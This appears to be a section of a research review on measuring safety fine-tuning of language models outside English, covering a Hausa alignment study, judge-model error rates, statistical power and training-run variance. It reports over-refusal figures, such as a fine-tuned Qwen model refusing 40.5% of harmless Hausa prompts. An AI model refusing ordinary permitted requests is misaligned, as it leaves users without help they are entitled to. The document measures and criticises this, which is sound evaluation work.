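In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of a measure hiding the effect of more data. They used Google Translate to translate 10,000 prompts with paired replies from an English safety collection into Hausa. People then corrected 3,000 of the examples and left the other 7,000 as they were. The corrections improved the grammar and the level of formality, replaced Western details with local ones, and restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened.

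The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on either the 3,000 corrected examples or all 10,000, and then applied DPO to each of the resulting models. They tested every version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts, with Google's Gemini as the judge. Gemini also rated the language of each reply as high, medium or low quality, which gives the score

Q = (N_high + ½ · N_medium)/N

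where N is the number of replies. A score of 1 means that every reply was clear, natural Hausa that addressed the prompt.

| Training | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
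| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The refusal rate was 100% before any training, but Gemini rated 96.2% of the untrained model's supposed refusals as low quality, and many were not refusals at all. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model rambled about the shop. This counted as a refusal because Gemini could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and it labeled the rambling "safe". A researcher who relied on the refusal rate would therefore put the saturation point at zero examples.

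The quality scores and over-refusal rates show that the amount of data did matter. When SFT used 10,000 examples instead of 3,000, the quality score rose from 0.238 to 0.350 and over-refusal fell from 40.5% to 24.5%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either change. However, these changes do not give a clean dose-response curve, because the additional examples were also uncorrected and came with more training.

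Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model to refuse fluently and DPO taught it to refuse more selectively. But the sample replies suggest that the DPO models may have over-refused less because they had lost the ability to write a refusal in Hausa. Both rambled about the candle shop much as the untrained model had, and both answered a question about a Hausa dish in Chinese. The researchers explain that the 7,000 additional pairs added little to DPO because each pair contrasts two safe replies of different quality, and so teaches nothing about the difference between refusing and complying.

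The over-refusal figures need some caution because the refusal and helpfulness columns cannot both follow the study's stated definitions. Gemini sorted replies to harmless prompts into helpful, partly helpful and refused, and a partly helpful reply earned half a point. If the untrained model refused only 9.6% of these prompts, its helpfulness score should have been at least 0.45, but the reported score is 0.256. The other rows have the same problem.

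Refusal quality is still worth measuring, since a refusal that a Hausa speaker cannot understand is of little use. But native speakers need to check it, and quality scores do not measure accuracy. One SFT model described *dahu*, a millet dish, as an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer high quality and helpful.

How researchers count invalid replies can affect the measured failure rate more than training does. This same Qwen model had a failure rate of 99% in Swahili in the study of MPO, which counted off-topic replies as failures. Its failure rate was zero in Hausa, where off-topic replies counted as safe. The languages and prompts differ, but Qwen is probably not that much safer in Hausa than in Swahili.

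### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with the right labels to choose from, a judge model will apply some of them wrongly. Let t be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and e the share of all other replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. If the true harmful-compliance rate is r, the measured rate will on average be

r_measured = e + (t − e) · r

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to correct scores for accuracy. When the true rate reaches zero, the measured rate is still e. In the next table, the model is equally safe in both languages, but the judge is worse in one.

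| True rate (invented data) | Measured in English (t = 95%, e = 1%) | Measured in language L (t = 80%, e = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Language L seems to level off at a rate five times as high as English's, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors. These errors also make L seem to level off sooner. If refusals follow the simple curve r(n), the measured curve has the same k, but its total fall is multiplied by t − e. The measured saturation point is therefore too low by k · ln(1/(t − e)) examples, or about 86 examples for L if k is 300.

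A judge that misses harmful replies makes a plateau look lower than it is. If it catches only 40% of harmful replies and flags no harmless ones, a true plateau of 20% is measured as 8%.

Researchers can undo the distortion if they know the error rates:

r = (r_measured − e)/(t − e)

To estimate t and e, people have to label a sample of the replies. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with error rates of 10% and 30%, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels, however many replies the judge model scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates holds for every model. This warning applies to a dose sweep because each dose produces a different model, and replies from a model trained on 1,000 examples may be harder or easier to judge than replies from one trained on none.

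Evidence from MSafeTemp suggests that judging is harder outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge about 2,500 replies to harmful prompts. They measured agreement with their main judge by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

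| Language tier | Agreement with Llama Guard 4 | Agreement with Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| High-resource | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Medium-resource | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Low-resource | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Agreement with Llama Guard, measured by kappa, also fell during training, from 0.53 for the original models to 0.35 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, since kappa tends to fall when one label becomes rare. In most disagreements, the main judge labeled a reply harmful and the other judge accepted it, often because the reply complied only partly.

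Scores from all the judges showed that the full training made the models much safer, but the scores differed on small changes. On one test, Llama's harmful compliance rose between SFT and DPO by 0.1 percentage points when scored by the main judge and by 7.3 points when scored by Llama Guard. Identifying a saturation point depends on differences of about this size.

Agreement between models does not show that any of them is right. Akinode and colleagues compared judge models' labels with those of native speakers. GPT-4.1 matched the native speakers on 80% of replies in Swahili, 70% in Hausa, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 matched them somewhat more often in Igbo and Amharic but less often in Swahili.

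GPT-4.1 may also have missed many harmful replies. It marked 4% to 10% of GPT-5.2's Hausa replies as harmful, depending on the prompt set, while native speakers marked 34% of the 50 they read. Those 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but that alone would probably not explain such a wide gap. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists overestimated performance in low-resource languages and reliance on a single judge as known problems.

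### What 315 prompts can detect

Suppose that a model gives harmful replies to 9 of MultiJail's 315 prompts in one language after 500 safety examples, and to 3 after 1,000, so that the rate falls from about 3% to 1%. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[r₁(1 − r₁)/N + r₂(1 − r₂)/N]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rates and N is the number of prompts. With rates of 3% and 1%, it is 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.2 points to a fall of 4.2. If the two models were equally safe, chance alone would split 12 harmful replies at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

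The curve might have levelled off before 500 examples or might still be falling steeply, so failing to find a difference is not evidence of a plateau. To claim a saturation point with a margin of one percentage point, researchers need to show that the remaining fall is probably smaller than one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test, with the margin fixed in advance. Even a model that gives no harmful replies to 315 prompts could have a true harmful-reply rate of nearly 1%.

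To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the harmful-response rate from 3% to 1%, researchers would need about 760 test prompts for each number of safety examples they compare. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2% would take about 3,800. Using harder prompts may be more practical than using thousands of easy ones, because harder prompts produce higher rates and often larger differences.

Translations of the same prompts are only a partial substitute for new ones. MultiJail's nine non-English languages give 2,835 replies, but a request that gets a harmful answer in Thai is more likely to get one in Korean too. If m replies share each prompt and their results have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent replies they are worth is

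N_effective = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is now the total number of replies. With nine languages and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,835 replies are worth about 830. Neuwinger and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole English source prompts together with all their translations. Their intervals for multilingual averages were a few percentage points wide, but Llama 3.3 70B's rate of 13% on the 200 original English prompts had an interval from 8.5% to 18%.

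Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

### Pairing the prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which can reveal differences that comparing averages would miss. In the example above, suppose the three prompts that get harmful replies after 1,000 examples were among the nine that did after 500. Six prompts have then improved and none has got worse, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the models were equally safe. If the three are all new failures, nine prompts have improved and three have got worse, and the probability is 15% again.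 The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers need to publish the result for each prompt as well as the average.

### Repeating the training

Results also vary randomly between training runs, and testing on more prompts does not reduce this variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small chat models on ordinary English instructions, which weakened their refusals. They trained five copies of each model with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which controls, for example, the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, harmful compliance on 440 prompts was 73% in one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 82% in another.

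Part of that gap came from randomness in the replies, because repeated tests of the same model also gave different results. But the copies differed even when the researchers removed this randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) notes that safety tests usually sample only one reply to each prompt, so they miss such variation.

Suppose otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one run at each dose, the difference between two doses has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with unlimited test prompts. Five runs at each dose lower that minimum to 1.9 points. Each run should also use a fresh sample of safety examples, because some examples are more effective than others. Almost all dose comparisons outside English come from single runs.

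### Spacing the doses

Nobody knows in advance whether a language's k is 50 or 2,000, so the doses have to cover a wide range. Multiplying each dose by a constant factor covers that range with few training runs. The table shows how much of the total fall is still to come at five doses, each four times the last, if refusals follow the simple curve.

| k | 25 examples | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
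| 50 | 61% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 92% | 72% | 26% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% | 4% |

Whatever the value of k, at least two doses fall on the slope and at least one falls at or near the plateau. Five equally spaced doses up to the same maximum would start at 1,280 examples. By then, a language with a k of 50 and one with a k of 300 would both have almost finished improving, so researchers could not tell them apart. Once researchers have found the bend in the curve with a first sweep, they can add doses around it.

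Five doses with five runs each come to 25 training runs per language, or 150 for six languages. Native speakers would need to label a sample of replies in every language at a low dose and a high one, to check whether the judge's errors change with dose. Researchers should also test the same models on harmless prompts to tell whether a low harmful-compliance rate comes from selective refusal, indiscriminate refusal or unusable replies.
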